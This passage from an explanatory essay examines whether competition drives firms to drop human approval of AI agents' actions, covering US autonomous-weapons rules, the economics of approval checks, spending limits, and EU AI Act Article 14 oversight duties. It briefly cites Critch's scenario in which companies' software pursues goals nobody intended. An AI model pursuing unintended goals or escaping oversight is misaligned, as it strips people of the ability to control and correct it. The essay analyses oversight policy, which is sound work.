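Congress may make the requirement more specific. In June 2026 a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or shut them down. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For conventional weapons, the bill would put a human on the loop but would not require a human to approve each attack. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

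Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could identify targets faster than people can verify them, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

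### When keeping approval pays

By the break-even rule in the opening section, competition favours removing an approval check only if the check costs more than the harm it prevents, if someone other than the firm pays for that harm, or if firms underestimate the harm.

Removing a check that prevents little harm may not matter much. If someone other than the firm bears the harm, courts and lawmakers can make the firm liable for it. In the earlier example with $5,000 errors and a five-minute wait, a firm that cares only about profit would keep the review if it had to pay for more than about 37% of the harm.

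But liability has limits. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and a court can't easily assign blame for the harm that worries Kulveit and colleagues, a loss of influence spread across thousands of companies.

Underestimated harm is harder to deal with because a firm that drops a useful check may do better than careful rivals for years before a rare disaster. By then, the careful firms may have gone out of business or dropped their own checks.

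The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a further reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI spreads slowly in consequential work because regulation holds it back and because systems that test well can still be unreliable in practice. AI has improved greatly since they wrote, but their claim is about adoption, so better models alone do not refute it. Slow adoption gives courts and regulators time to respond, but it does not show that companies will keep a person approving decisions once a system is reliable enough to sell. A regulator that accepts good safety data may then allow them to remove that person.

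### Whether rivals have to follow

The larger the advantage from removing human approval, the sooner rivals have to respond. Suppose firms without human approval start with 5% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 8%. The firms without human approval would need about 160 years to reach half the market. If they grew by 30% a year and the others by 5%, they would need about 14 years.

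Imitation can be much quicker than this, but competition does not always force it. Even a monopolist would dismiss a reviewer whose wages exceeded the losses the reviewer prevented. Automation throughout an industry is therefore weak evidence that competition drove it, or that any firm wanted to keep people involved.

A firm's reasons for automating affect how it will respond to regulation. Firms that would prefer to keep human approval, but would lose out to competitors if they did so alone, should welcome a rule that makes all firms keep it, while firms that are glad to save the wages will oppose it.

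A common rule can remove the reward for speed, as batch auctions would for tiny differences in trading speed. Such a rule works best when one authority covers all the competitors. California can set conditions for every robotaxi on its roads, but a software company may be able to serve the same customers from a country with looser rules. The argument then applies to governments, which compete with each other and have no regulator above them.

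### Losing approval without losing control

A firm acting alone would find it hard to bring back human approval, because it would be slower than its rivals and might no longer have staff who could do the job. Even an industry-wide rule may come too late if the work has grown to depend on automation. People could not approve 22 million share trades a day, for example. But regulators imposed limits and automatic halts on trading after the crashes, so an industry that can't return to human approval can still accept other controls.

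People can stop approving an agent's actions and still have some control over them, contrary to what the argument's last step assumes. For example, capping an agent's total spending gives a person some control over thousands of payments they will never see. Approving each payment gives them very little control if they don't read what they approve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

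Limits have weaknesses too. The person setting them has to anticipate what could go wrong. A strict limit can lose a firm business, just as slow approval does, so competition may push firms to loosen it. A firm might also let software choose the limits, and the same argument would then apply to that decision.

Good limits also do not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company could have perfect control over its AI agents while the workers it no longer needs lose their bargaining power. But full automation does not by itself make a company act against people's interests. Software that faithfully pursued its owners' interests could serve them well without needing their approval. Critch's scenario ends badly because the companies' software pursues goals nobody intended, so it depends on a failure of alignment as well as on competition.

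### What Europe's oversight rule demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as education and the administration of justice. This requirement would not normally cover an agent that quotes freight prices or writes ordinary software. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

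Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

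This generally does not require anyone to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. However, if a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for some police and border work.

These rules were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

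Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the duty will work well for agents. It relies on a person being able to follow what the system is doing in real time, but agents may act at superhuman speed and interact with other agents. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

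Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in oversight duties between the companies that build high-risk systems and those that use them. The builder must provide for oversight but can leave some of the measures to the user. The user must assign competent people and monitor the system, but has no clear duty to put complex oversight measures in place, and their cost gives it a reason not to.

Article 14 applies to every company selling high-risk systems in the EU, so it could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But companies can still compete by choosing the lightest oversight that counts as appropriate and proportionate. Technical standards expected by the end of 2026 may narrow that choice, though Gardhouse and colleagues note that most members of the body writing them come from industry.
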